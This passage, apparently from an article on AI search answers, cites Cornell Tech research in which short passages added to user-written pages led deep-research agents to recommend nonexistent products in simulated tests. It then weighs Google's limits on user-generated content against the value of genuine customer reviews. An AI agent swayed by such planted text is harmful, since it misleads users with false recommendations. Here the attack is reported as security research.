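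Search Engine Land's *A 13-word edit can steer what deep-research AI agents recommend* reports that Cornell Tech researchers, in simulated tests, got research agents to recommend nonexistent products by adding short passages to user-written pages. After AI Overviews gave some absurd answers in 2024, Google announced in *AI Overviews* that it was limiting user-generated content in answers that could give misleading advice. A strict limit on such content in shopping answers would also exclude customers who have used the product and have nothing to sell. These customers may be the only independent source on a small help desk tool that no tester has reviewed.
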